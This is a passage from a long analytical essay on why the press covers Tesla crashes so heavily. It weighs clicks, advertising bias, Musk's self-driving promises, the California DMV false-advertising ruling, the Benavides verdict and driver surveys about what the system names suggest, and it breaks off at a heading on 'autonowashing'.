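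The Bloomberg columnist was more careful, granting that Tesla's supporters "have a point", given that some 42,000 Americans had died in road crashes in 2020. The columnist criticized other organizations' headlines about a "driverless Tesla" and left open whether Autopilot had been on at all, but argued that the crash deserved coverage because it combined two deaths, a fire and very odd circumstances. A crash with those three features would probably have interested a national reporter whatever the make of car, although reporters would have asked a different question about the empty driver's seat if the car hadn't been a Tesla.

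The Associated Press article that survives as CBS News' *AP Fact Check* checks four claims by Musk and Tesla about the safety of the cars. It does not defend the agency's coverage of the Utah crash, although the AP is often said to have done so and the Slashdot summary used the word "defended". On the "amazing" survival of the Utah driver, for instance, the AP agreed that her injuries were minor for such a speed, then listed recent Tesla crashes in which people had died. It came closest to giving a reason for the coverage when it noted that federal investigators were opening their fourth inquiry into a Tesla crash that year, but it did not discuss whether a broken ankle belonged on a front page.

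### Clicks and dislike

Critics have a less flattering explanation. CleanTechnica's *Some Thoughts On Why Mainstream Media Reports On Every Tesla Crash* argued that news organizations ignore crashes of petrol cars because there are too many of them and they attract fewer clicks than Tesla crashes, and that some reporters dislike Musk or dislike change. The article responded to reports from March 2021 about a Tesla that had hit a parked police car in Michigan. The 22-year-old driver had a suspended license and said Autopilot was on. A local station's headline began "Tesla on autopilot crashes into state police patrol car", which in CleanTechnica's view excused the driver.

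The claim about clicks is probably right, at least for some outlets. Harcup and O'Neill cite a study of the five largest Dutch newspapers, which found that audience clicks influenced which stories editors selected, and research on more than 300 American editors that had similar findings. Jalopnik denied that clicks were the reason for its coverage and said its writers earn no more for criticizing a company, but it called clicks the "obvious" reason and never disputed that Tesla crashes attract them. CleanTechnica gave no traffic figures. Neither side has shown how many readers a Tesla crash brings in compared with an equally severe crash involving another make, such as Toyota.

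Editors who report Tesla crashes to attract readers should also run more of everything else about Tesla, including new models, sales figures and flattering reviews, while editors who dislike the company should run more of the bad news and less of the good. The Slovenian count of electric-car articles fits the first pattern, since Tesla led by a wide margin in articles on all subjects, but it didn't separate favorable articles from unfavorable ones. As evidence of dislike, CleanTechnica wrote that CNBC and Bloomberg showed no interest when a friend's Tesla filmed a road-rage incident, including a clear view of the other driver's face. They probably wouldn't have wanted the same footage from a Ford either.

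The Michigan headline is better evidence that something goes wrong, but a writer needn't dislike Tesla to produce it. Galtung and Ruge predicted that once editors have picked an event, they play up whatever made it newsworthy. If automation is why a crash made the news, the headline will lead with automation, and the suspended license will appear further down. EVwire, a news site for electric-car enthusiasts, described the consequence after the Katy crash: an early claim becomes the story, and the data that arrive days later never displace it.

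Some critics use the same news judgment. CleanTechnica reported on the Tesla in the swimming pool five years after it objected that newspapers cover unimportant Tesla crashes.

### Advertising and the coverage of recalls

Newspapers could also have a commercial motive that doesn't depend on clicks. Carmakers are among the biggest advertisers in American newspapers, but Tesla bought almost no advertising for most of its history. If newspapers treat their advertisers more gently, Tesla would get harsher coverage than its rivals even from editors with no opinion about Musk.

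Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2017) tested the first half of that idea in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*. They collected over 13,600 articles about safety recalls from 115 American daily newspapers, published between 2000 and 2014. The articles covered more than 1,800 recalls by nine manufacturers: Chrysler, Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Kia, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen. They combined the articles with monthly figures for each manufacturer's advertising spending in each paper, which averaged $102,300.

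Recalls suit the purpose because readers and advertisers want opposite things. Someone who owns a recalled Ford wants to know about it, and Ford would rather the paper kept quiet. In the study's simple model, a newspaper that suppresses recall news loses some readers, so a manufacturer must offer at least enough advertising to replace the lost profit:

minimum advertising = (ρ − m) × ξ × p × v

Here ρ is the price of a copy, m is the cost of producing it, ξ measures how many readers are undecided about subscribing, p is the chance of a recall, and v is the value of the news to a reader. The manufacturer will pay if the damage to its reputation would cost it more than the payment. Real newspapers need not make such explicit deals, and an editor might only hesitate before assigning another story about a loyal customer.

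Beattie and colleagues found that newspapers were less likely to write about a manufacturer's recalls after it had advertised more with them. They compared each newspaper's coverage of each manufacturer at different times, allowing for local car ownership and the number of vehicles recalled. In an average month, a given paper had a 7.1% chance of writing about a given manufacturer's recalls. Doubling the advertising over the previous two years lowered this chance by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which is 3% to 10% of the starting figure. In a simple comparison without these adjustments, newspapers with more of a manufacturer's advertising published more about its recalls, probably because manufacturers advertise where many people already own their cars.

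The effect was larger for the biggest advertisers. When one of them raised its spending by one standard deviation, a typical gap between high and low spending, the average newspaper published 24% less about that company's recalls. Coverage fell most for recalls involving serious defects or many vehicles. Advertising from the previous six months or from more than two years earlier made no difference, so the researchers thought that a steady relationship mattered more than a sudden burst of spending.

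Newspapers were more easily influenced when they were short of money. The effect grew after Craigslist, a website with free classified advertisements, came to a paper's area and took some of its income. It was smaller in cities with more than two newspapers, where a paper that left out a story risked losing readers to one that ran it. There was also suggestive evidence of harm, since fewer people tended to die in a manufacturer's cars after its recalls when newspapers had covered those recalls more. Beattie and colleagues (2021) later published the study in the journal *Management Science* with the same main findings.

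Tesla wasn't one of the nine manufacturers, so applying this to Tesla is an inference. But there is solid evidence that it spends little on advertising. In 2020 its board advised shareholders to vote against a proposal on paid advertising (Tesla, 2020). Fortune (2024) reported outside estimates that the company spent $175,000 on digital advertising in 2022 and $6.4 million in 2023. General Motors, Stellantis, Ford and Toyota each spent more than $1 billion, according to Sherwood News. Tesla set up a 40-person advertising content team but dismissed it four months later, in April 2024. According to SlashGear, the company still bought no television, newspaper or billboard advertising.

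To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose Tesla spent $1,000 per newspaper over two years, compared with about $2.5 million for the average manufacturer in the study. That is about eleven halvings. If each adds 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, the chance of a recall story would rise from 7.1% to between 9% and 15%, giving Tesla between a third more coverage and about twice as much. This applies the estimate well beyond ordinary differences in spending, and the result depends on the invented $1,000. With $1 instead, the upper figure would be about three times the coverage.

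The rest of the inference is weaker. A paper can quietly ignore a recall, but a fatal crash is harder to ignore because police and local television publicize it. The study ended in 2014 and covered daily newspapers, while much of the Tesla coverage comes from news agencies, broadcasters and websites that compete fiercely, and competition weakened the effect. On the other hand, larger newspapers responded to advertising at least as much as small ones, so national papers aren't necessarily more independent. Tesla's low advertising may explain why some papers are gentler with its rivals, but it doesn't explain why anyone would seek out a minor Tesla crash in Utah.

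### Cases with some of the ingredients missing

A typical Tesla crash story combines automation, a famous brand, a famous chief executive and often a battery fire, so we can't tell from it which of these attracted the editor. Other episodes had only some of these features.

Late in 2013, three Teslas caught fire after collisions within two months, and NHTSA opened an inquiry. In January 2014 Tesla recalled 29,000 charging adapters because of a fire risk, and Nusca (2014), in *Why the Tesla recall matters*, complained of "wall-to-wall coverage". General Motors was then recalling 370,000 trucks over a fault that had caused at least eight fires, but Nusca, a Fortune editor, doubted that buyers would come to associate GM with fire. He gave no count of stories, and the recall news spread the day after the Detroit auto show opened, when many car reporters were looking for something to write about.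 Even so, Tesla was clearly attracting unusual attention before Autopilot existed. Nusca thought Musk had invited this by becoming the industry's media darling, because a company that seeks press attention can't limit it to favorable coverage.

Toyota's troubles in 2009 and 2010 show that an established carmaker can receive the same treatment. In August 2009 an off-duty highway patrol officer and three members of his family died near San Diego when their Lexus, a Toyota brand, accelerated out of control. One of them had called the emergency services from the moving car, and news programs played the recording. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles, and its president testified before Congress. In 2011 NHTSA, working with NASA engineers, reported that it had found no electronic fault to explain the high-speed cases, though many people had suspected one. Toyota had no celebrity in charge and no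 self-driving feature to sell. It was also a very large advertiser and one of the nine manufacturers in the recall study, but the story was still widely covered. Like later Tesla stories, it raised the frightening possibility that the car had acted against its driver's intentions.

Uber's fatal crash in March 2018 involved an automated car that was not a Tesla. The test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver looked away. Police released video from inside the car within days, and news organizations around the world ran the story. Jalopnik cited the crash as evidence that the whole industry, not only Tesla, was still working out faults in its systems. The crash caused the first pedestrian death of its kind and would have been news whoever had built the car, so it is weak evidence of how the press would treat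 a company's tenth such crash.

A crash involving Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors controlled, is a better match for the smaller Tesla stories because the victim survived. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet. The human driver fled, but most of the coverage concerned Cruise, especially after California suspended its permits and accused it of withholding part of the video. An accusation that a company misled its regulator is news in any industry, so automation doesn't fully explain the coverage here either.

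| Episode | Was the car driving itself? | Tesla and Musk? | What else made it news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota, 2009–2010 | No, though people suspected the electronics | No | Deaths, an emergency call, millions of recalled cars |
| Tesla fires, 2013 | No | Yes | New technology, a cluster of fires, a federal inquiry |
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Yes | No | First pedestrian death of its kind, police video |
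| Cruise in San Francisco, 2023 | Yes | No | A dragged pedestrian, a dispute over video, suspended permits |

A crash can therefore become national news when it involves automation alone, a Tesla alone, or, as with Toyota, neither. Because journalists chose to cover all four episodes prominently, these cases can't show how often a Ford or Uber crash goes unnoticed.

Evidence from China comes closer to everyday crash coverage. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes related to new energy vehicles* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on a system that automatically gathers crash reports from Chinese online media. New energy vehicles run entirely or mainly on something other than conventional fuel, and most are electric. Between 2015 and 2022 the system found 2,927 crashes involving them, or 1.1% of the total. To judge whether that is disproportionate, we would need to know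 their share of traffic, which rose steeply over those eight years.

The study is more informative about what the reports contained. Reports that gave a cause mentioned brake failure in 55.6% of crashes involving new energy vehicles and 18.3% of those involving other vehicles. Brakes are unlikely to fail that often. Drivers who press the wrong pedal commonly believe the brakes failed, and a reporter may have no other source. The reports also placed 83.6% of the new-energy crashes and 72.2% of the others on rainy days. It doesn't rain that much in China, so reporters presumably mention the weather mostly when it is bad. If they likewise mention a fault mostly when the kind of car is unfamiliar, readers will hear more about faults in electric cars, whoever makes them.

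Musk's influence on these choices is the hardest to isolate, because every Tesla crash since 2008 has happened with him in charge. The best clue is the coverage of Tesla fires in 2013. Editors gave those fires more attention than a much larger recall at General Motors, even though Musk was far less famous than he is now and had not yet sold anyone Autopilot.

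## How promises about Autopilot turn a crash into a test

Musk had not yet promised a self-driving Tesla when the fires of 2013 made the news. Since 2016, he and his company have promised one many times, often with a date, and reporters can now check each crash against those promises.

### The promises and what came of them

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" at a level of safety "substantially greater than that of a human driver", according to the full text in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016). The promise covered the equipment, and the software would come later. At first the new cars did less than older ones, because Tesla had not yet enabled even their automatic emergency braking. CleanTechnica warned that the cars would not drive themselves when sold. But The Christian Science Monitor's *All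 new Teslas will come with self-driving hardware, Musk says* reported that Musk described the goal as "Level 5" autonomy, which means a car that never needs a human driver. He also said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, a deadline that passed without the trip.

Tesla released a video that year in which a Model X already seemed to drive itself. The caption read, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Musk tweeted that "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)" through city streets and onto a highway, then finds a parking space.

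Ashok Elluswamy, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, explained how the company had made the video when he testified in 2022 in a lawsuit over the fatal California crash of March 2018. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, and drivers had taken over during test runs. When Tesla tried to show that the car could park itself, a test car hit a fence in the company's parking lot. Elluswamy said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. Companies often demonstrate prototypes, but neither the caption nor Musk's tweet told viewers that the video showed one.

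Musk made the best-known forecast in April 2019, at an investor event called Autonomy Day. He said that "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis", as quoted in Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. He acknowledged that regulators would not approve them everywhere. He also repeated that every Tesla then in production had the necessary technology and needed only new software. Investors seemed unconvinced, and the shares fell 3.9%, according to Fortune (2019).

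Musk made a similar claim on an earnings call in October 2025. He said new software would turn the millions of Teslas already on the road into "full self-driving cars", according to CapEdge's *Tesla, Inc. Q3 2025 Earnings Transcript*. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that he was confident of achieving unsupervised driving at a safety level "much greater than a human". Parameter reported that he also expected to remove safety drivers from large parts of Austin by the end of that year.

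A year later Elluswamy, by then Tesla's head of AI, gave investors a new date of the second quarter of 2027 for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, pointed out that this promise was smaller than the earlier ones. Owners would add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, so the cars could drive unsupervised only where that fleet already operates.

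| Date | Promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | All new Teslas have the hardware to drive themselves | Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought Full Self-Driving |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | The service began in June 2025 and, according to Lambert, covered six US metropolitan areas in October 2026 with a small fleet |
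| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of the year | Tesla began carrying passengers there without a monitor in January 2026, in a small number of cars |
| October 2025 | A software update will make millions of cars self-driving | Owners must still supervise FSD |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars by the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

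Tesla has delivered part of what it promised, years late. Its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that it opened sales of the Cybercab to some customers in November 2026. The service is small. Lambert describes zones that cover only part of each city, where the cars mostly avoid highways and the harder streets. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still has a safety driver. In October, Tesla reported nearly 2 million unsupervised miles. It has also announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but that figure may include supervised driving.

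### How California judged the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, filed formal accusations against Tesla in November 2023. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla published those words in 2021 and still cannot, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

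Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by taking no action. It also claimed a constitutional right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge who heard the case in July 2025, found both names misleading, but for different reasons. She placed "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, and called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The distinction makes sense because a buyer who knows that an aircraft's autopilot still needs a pilot could read "Autopilot" correctly, but "full self-driving" has no similarly innocent meaning.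 Cox thought a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with Full Self-Driving Capability did not need a driver's "constant, undivided attention", and that this belief was wrong both technologically and legally, in a passage quoted in Guessing Headlights' *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California*.

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and said it would suspend the dealer license if Tesla did not address its use of the word "Autopilot" within 60 days.

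Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada in January 2026. On 17 February the California DMV confirmed that the company had stopped using the name in its marketing in the state (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already changed the name of its other driver-assistance system, FSD, to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Around the time of the DMV's confirmation, it stopped selling FSD outright for $8,000 and offered only a $99 monthly subscription (Electrek, 2026). Tesla had promised people who bought FSD outright that their cars would eventually drive unsupervised, but monthly subscribers have no claim to that.

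While complying with the decision, Tesla also sued the DMV to overturn it. In its complaint, dated 13 February, Tesla called the "false advertiser" label baseless and argued that the agency never proved consumers were confused about whether the cars needed a driver. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* covers the suit more neutrally than Electrek, which called it audacious and noted that in a poll Tesla commissioned for its own defense, about a third of buyers were at least partly confused.

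The DMV decided a case about advertising, mostly on Tesla's website. It did not find that a name had caused any crash or rule on Musk's forecasts. But in the decision, Cox thought an ordinary buyer would take "Full Self-Driving" to mean that the car drove itself, which weakens a common defense of Tesla, that only careless journalists read it that way.

Showing who relied on the wording is harder. In a separate case, buyers are suing Tesla over its self-driving claims, and the company has asked a federal appeals court to stop them from suing as a group. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, Tesla argues that nobody has shown that all of them saw the statement on its web page.

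### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to consider Tesla's promises alongside a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed.

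In August 2025 the jurors put 33% of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla was to pay $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two amounts together are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in total compensation.

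The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, describes the plaintiffs' claims in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which it filed in support of Tesla. The plaintiffs said the car did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, use a camera to check that the driver was watching, or brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

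Musk's promises became relevant because, under one of Florida's legal tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Consumers' expectations depend partly on what the manufacturer has told them. Hawkins reports in *Tesla asks court to toss wrongful death verdict* that when Tesla asked the judge that August to throw out the verdict, it objected to the plaintiffs' use of Musk's past statements about autonomy.

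Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that drivers already knew they had to watch the road. It says an ordinary consumer who was steering and accelerating would not have expected the car to take back control. It also warns that automatic braking for objects beside the road could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there, and that large verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) focuses on the $200 million in punitive damages, arguing that a company shouldn't be punished for an accident that the jury blamed mainly on the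 driver.

A jury can hold Tesla partly responsible for a driver's misplaced trust, so even if the verdict survives, it won't establish that Autopilot was driving when the car hit the SUV. Still, the case has made Tesla's promises about Autopilot matter more in later crash stories. Electrek reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial and has settled at least four other Autopilot cases since. A reporter covering a new crash can reasonably ask whether it will end up in court too.

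### Why a promise makes a crash newsworthy

Journalists who defend the coverage rarely set out their reasoning in full. It could go like this:

1. Tesla tells the public that its cars drive themselves, or soon will, and more safely than people do.
2. Anyone can compare that claim with what the cars do on public roads.
3. A crash with the system engaged seems to be evidence against the claim.
4. The public has an interest in whether the claim is true, because people buy the cars, invest in the company and share roads with its software.
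5. So a crash with the system engaged is news in a way that an ordinary crash is not.

A Tesla crash can test the company's public promises about Autopilot. When a Toyota Corolla runs into a fire truck, readers learn only about one driver, because Toyota has never said that the car drives itself.

After investigators reported on the fatal crash in Katy, Texas, Condon (2026) wrote in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* that it had drawn national attention "because" Musk was trying to reassure the public about self-driving. He was preparing to turn hundreds of thousands of Teslas already on the road into fully automatic cars. CNBC had made the same connection three weeks earlier, before anyone outside Tesla had confirmed what the software was doing. Its report, which 凤凰网 relayed in Chinese, ended with Musk's efforts to keep investors confident and the company's long-promised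 robotaxi fleet. Both articles link the crash to Tesla's promises, so critics don't have to infer the connection, but a reporter's explanation doesn't prove why dozens of editors ran the story. The crash also had a dramatic video and a victim killed in her own home.

The case for treating a crash as a test of Tesla's promises is weakest where it moves from what Tesla says its cars will do to what they do now. Tesla has long told owners to keep their hands on the wheel, and its website says that the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". If its promises are about future software, a crash in 2018 could not have refuted them. But Tesla has also sold its cars with claims in the present tense, such as "Tesla drives itself" and "no action required", and people can fairly test those claims against what the cars do now.

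Defenders of Tesla also point out that many of the drivers weren't paying attention. That matters a great deal in assigning blame, but less in judging the company's promise. The driver in South Jordan was looking at her phone with her hands off the wheel, so the car was close to driving unsupervised. If a company promises that people will soon be able to sleep in the car, then how it drives when nobody is watching is relevant evidence. The Katy crash is little evidence of how well the system drives, because the driver caused it by overriding the system, having pressed the accelerator to the floor.

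The argument also justifies less coverage than it may seem to. It gives no reason to report a crash unless the system was engaged, and each crash of a familiar kind adds less to what the public knows. The first Tesla to hit a stopped emergency vehicle revealed a weakness. By the twentieth such crash, readers mostly learn that Tesla hasn't fixed it. That is still worth reporting, but perhaps in a single article that covers all twenty.

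### Claims about ability and claims about rates

Tesla makes claims about what its cars can do, such as driving through a city with no human input, and about how often things go wrong, such as the claim that they are safer than a human driver. A crash counts very differently against these two kinds of claim.

A single crash can count against a claim about what a car can do. If Tesla says a car can drive without anyone's help and the car accelerates toward a stopped truck on a clear road, it has failed to do part of what Tesla claimed. The crash doesn't fully refute the claim, because people who can drive also crash sometimes, but it can expose a specific weakness that investigators can then check for in other cars. NHTSA has opened defect investigations into Tesla's software after fairly few similar crashes.

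A claim about rates is almost immune to a single crash. By October 2025, Tesla owners had driven 6 billion miles with FSD (Supervised), according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Take the national figure that Musk used in 2018, one death for every 86 million miles:

expected deaths at the national rate = 6,000 million ÷ 86 million ≈ 70

expected deaths if the system is ten times as safe = 70 ÷ 10 = 7

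If deaths happen independently of one another, the chance of at least one death with the much safer system is

1 − e^(−7) ≈ 99.9%

With a system only as safe as the average driver, the chance is even closer to 100%. News of one death is therefore almost equally likely whether the system is average or ten times better, and a reader who hears about it has learned next to nothing about which is true. Seven deaths and seventy deaths would be very different evidence, but a reader needs the total for that, and no single crash story contains it. (The drivers were supervising, so even the total would measure the human and the software together.)

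This helps explain why newspapers and Musk don't address each other's points. When Musk promises unsupervised driving that is much safer than a human, he makes a claim about ability and a claim about safety. A newspaper reports a crash as evidence about ability, and Musk answers with a rate, as he did in the week of the Utah crash. To test the claim about safety, a reporter has to divide crashes by miles, as Gioino (2026) attempted to do for Austin in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*.

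News coverage is also a lopsided test of ability. When a car handles a difficult junction correctly, that is evidence for the promise, but reporters rarely cover it. So even if every crash story is accurate, people who follow the news will see many more failures than successes. Tesla and its fans supply some of the missing successes by posting videos of good drives, though they select their evidence too.

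### Ford and Xiaomi

Besides its promises about Autopilot, Tesla could also get more coverage because Musk is famous, because its owners drive more assisted miles and so have more crashes, or because the technology is new. Crashes involving other manufacturers' systems help to distinguish between these explanations.

Ford promised less than Tesla did. It sells BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, for hands-free driving on pre-approved highways, with a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. When Ford introduced BlueCruise in 2021, its chief executive, Jim Farley, tweeted that Ford had tested it in the real world so that its customers didn't have to, which many people took as a dig at Tesla.

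In February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car on a highway in San Antonio and killed its driver. The next month another Mach-E hit stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed two people. The NTSB investigated both crashes, and in April NHTSA opened a defect investigation covering about 130,000 vehicles. News agencies reported the investigations nationally. Automation can therefore bring a crash national attention without Musk or a promise of full self-driving.

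Nobody seems to have counted the stories to see whether the two Ford crashes got as much attention as comparable Tesla crashes. The comparison is also difficult because Ford itself took two weeks to learn of the San Antonio crash, so reporters at the scene could hardly have known that BlueCruise was on. With a Tesla, reporters tend to ask about Autopilot on the first day. Tesla's promises probably contribute to that habit, but so would its fame and its long record of such crashes. If Ford's crashes did get less coverage, the difference would not show which of the three was responsible, because Ford has less of all of them.

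The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi is a better match for Tesla. It began selling its first car, the electric SU7, in 2024, and its founder, Lei Jun, is a celebrity in China who presents the products himself. Like other Chinese carmakers at the time, Xiaomi advertised its driver assistance as "smart driving".

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to Xiaomi, the car was traveling at 116 km/h with its assistance system engaged as it approached roadworks that closed the lane. The system warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, and within a few seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at roughly 97 km/h. The crash dominated Chinese news for days, international news agencies covered it, and Xiaomi's shares fell by more than 5% in one day.

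The government responded to the advertising as well as the technology. On 16 April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met representatives of nearly 60 carmakers and told them not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" to promote driver assistance. The ministry also restricted tests of unfinished software on customers. Chinese regulators acted on a whole industry's wording within three weeks of one crash, while California took more than four years from opening its investigation to ruling against Tesla's product names.

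The reaction in China makes it hard to believe that this kind of coverage requires hostility to Musk. It doesn't show that promises are enough on their own, because Xiaomi also had a famous founder and a new car, and the crash had three young victims. Most Chinese carmakers were making similar claims, so the claims can't explain why this crash drew so much more attention than others. They do explain why people asked whether the words "smart driving" had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, a question nobody would have asked about an ordinary car.

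High mileage could explain a large number of Tesla stories, but not why a single minor crash, like the one in Utah, becomes national news. Novelty would explain that in 2016 or 2018, but it should have worn off by now. It may have lasted partly because Tesla keeps making new promises. The questions a crash raises have changed from Autopilot on highways in 2018 to cars without steering wheels in 2026.

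If Tesla's product names caused much of the attention to its crashes, coverage should have fallen after the company dropped "Autopilot" and added "(Supervised)" to FSD. The Katy crash was still national news four months after the DMV confirmed the change. Reporters connected it with Musk's plans for driverless cars instead of the product's name. It is only one crash, and a shocking one, but it suggests that Musk's forecasts now matter more to editors than what Tesla calls the system.

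### How newspapers treat the promise and the accidents

Newspapers also help spread the promises. A 2021 content analysis of five German newspapers and news sites is one of the few attempts to measure both halves of the coverage. The researchers collected 359 articles about autonomous driving from May 2017 to October 2018, in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Spiegel Online, Bild.de and Zeit Online. Their definition of autonomous driving included cars that still need a driver.

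The coverage was mostly neutral but somewhat hopeful. About 74% of the articles were neutral overall, but 59% mentioned at least one opportunity the technology offered, while only 35% mentioned a risk. Safety was both the most common benefit and the most common danger mentioned.

They then compared articles from the 14 days after an accident with those from other times. More articles appeared in months with prominent accidents, including January 2018, when a Tesla hit a parked fire truck, and March 2018, when Uber and Tesla had fatal crashes. The tone was more negative after an accident, particularly in headlines. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the link between a recent accident and tone was modest, at 0.23 for headlines and 0.15 for whole articles. The balance of hopeful and worried arguments did not change measurably.

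After an accident, the German papers changed how they described the technology more than what they argued about it. Someone who read only the headlines would have got a gloomier impression than someone who read the articles. This fits the idea that journalists treat a crash as a test in their headlines, but it also suggests that they didn't use the occasion to reconsider whether the promises about the technology were realistic.

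They often left out the information a reader would need to do so. 42% of the articles did not indicate how automated the vehicle was, and only two articles referred to an official classification such as the SAE levels. The researchers counted 350 different terms for the vehicles, including "robot" and "self-steering car". Articles gave slightly more technical detail after accidents, but the effect soon faded.

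The findings apply to Tesla only indirectly. The study didn't separate Tesla from other companies, and it ended before the robotaxi forecast of 2019. Its search for the phrase "autonomous driving" would also have missed crash reports that mentioned only "Autopilot". But if American coverage is similar, readers hear about the promise in general terms for months, then see a crash in a headline, and often can't tell whether the crashed car was the kind that was promised.

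## What the public expects of the cars and how it reacts to their crashes

Many people who read about a crash already misunderstand what cars can do. In March 2021 the polling firm Harris surveyed 1,052 American adults, and 62% thought a self-driving vehicle was already on sale, although no American dealer sold one (Tech Brew, 2021). In the same poll, 21% said they had ridden in a car with Level 2 features switched on. Tech Brew found that figure suspiciously high and guessed that people were confusing driver assistance with self-driving. Readers who confuse the two may think a Tesla crash is the failure of a driverless car.

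### What drivers read into the names

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested whether the names of these systems add to the confusion. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, few of whom had ever used a Level 2 system. Interviewers gave each driver two of five system names, chosen at random, without naming the manufacturers, and asked what would be safe to do with each system on.

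According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of the drivers who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. At most 33% thought so for any of the other four names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist). Six percent thought it would be fine to nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

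Because IIHS assigned the names at random, differences between the people who answered can't explain the gap of at least 15 points. The word "Autopilot" alone may not explain it either, because Tesla's system had been in the news for years by 2018, while hardly anyone had heard of Driving Assistant Plus. Some drivers must have recognized Autopilot and answered from what they knew of Musk's promises or of the crashes. The survey also shows that much of the misunderstanding has nothing to do with Tesla's choice of name, since up to a third of drivers thought the same of systems with duller names.

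IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed regular users of three systems, about 200 owners each of cars with Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. It asked whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users.

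Among owners, Autopilot no longer came first. With groups of 200, the 11-point gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is only slightly larger than chance could produce, but the gap between those two and ProPILOT is far too large to be chance. The systems' design explains some of the differences. Cadillac built Super Cruise for hands-free driving and advertised it with drivers clapping along to a song, whereas ProPILOT needs hands on the wheel almost all the time. The owners differed too. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, Autopilot owners tended to be younger, and both groups were mostly men, while ProPILOT owners included about as many women as men. IIHS thought design and marketing had both contributed, but its survey can't separate their effects.

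These surveys predate the current form of FSD (Supervised) and Tesla's decision to drop the name "Autopilot". There is much less evidence about FSD. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) interviewed 17 people who had used it for at least six months about how far they trusted it and how open they found Tesla about its abilities. The interviews can show how owners reason, but there are too few to show how many owners expect too much of the car.

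### Autonowashing

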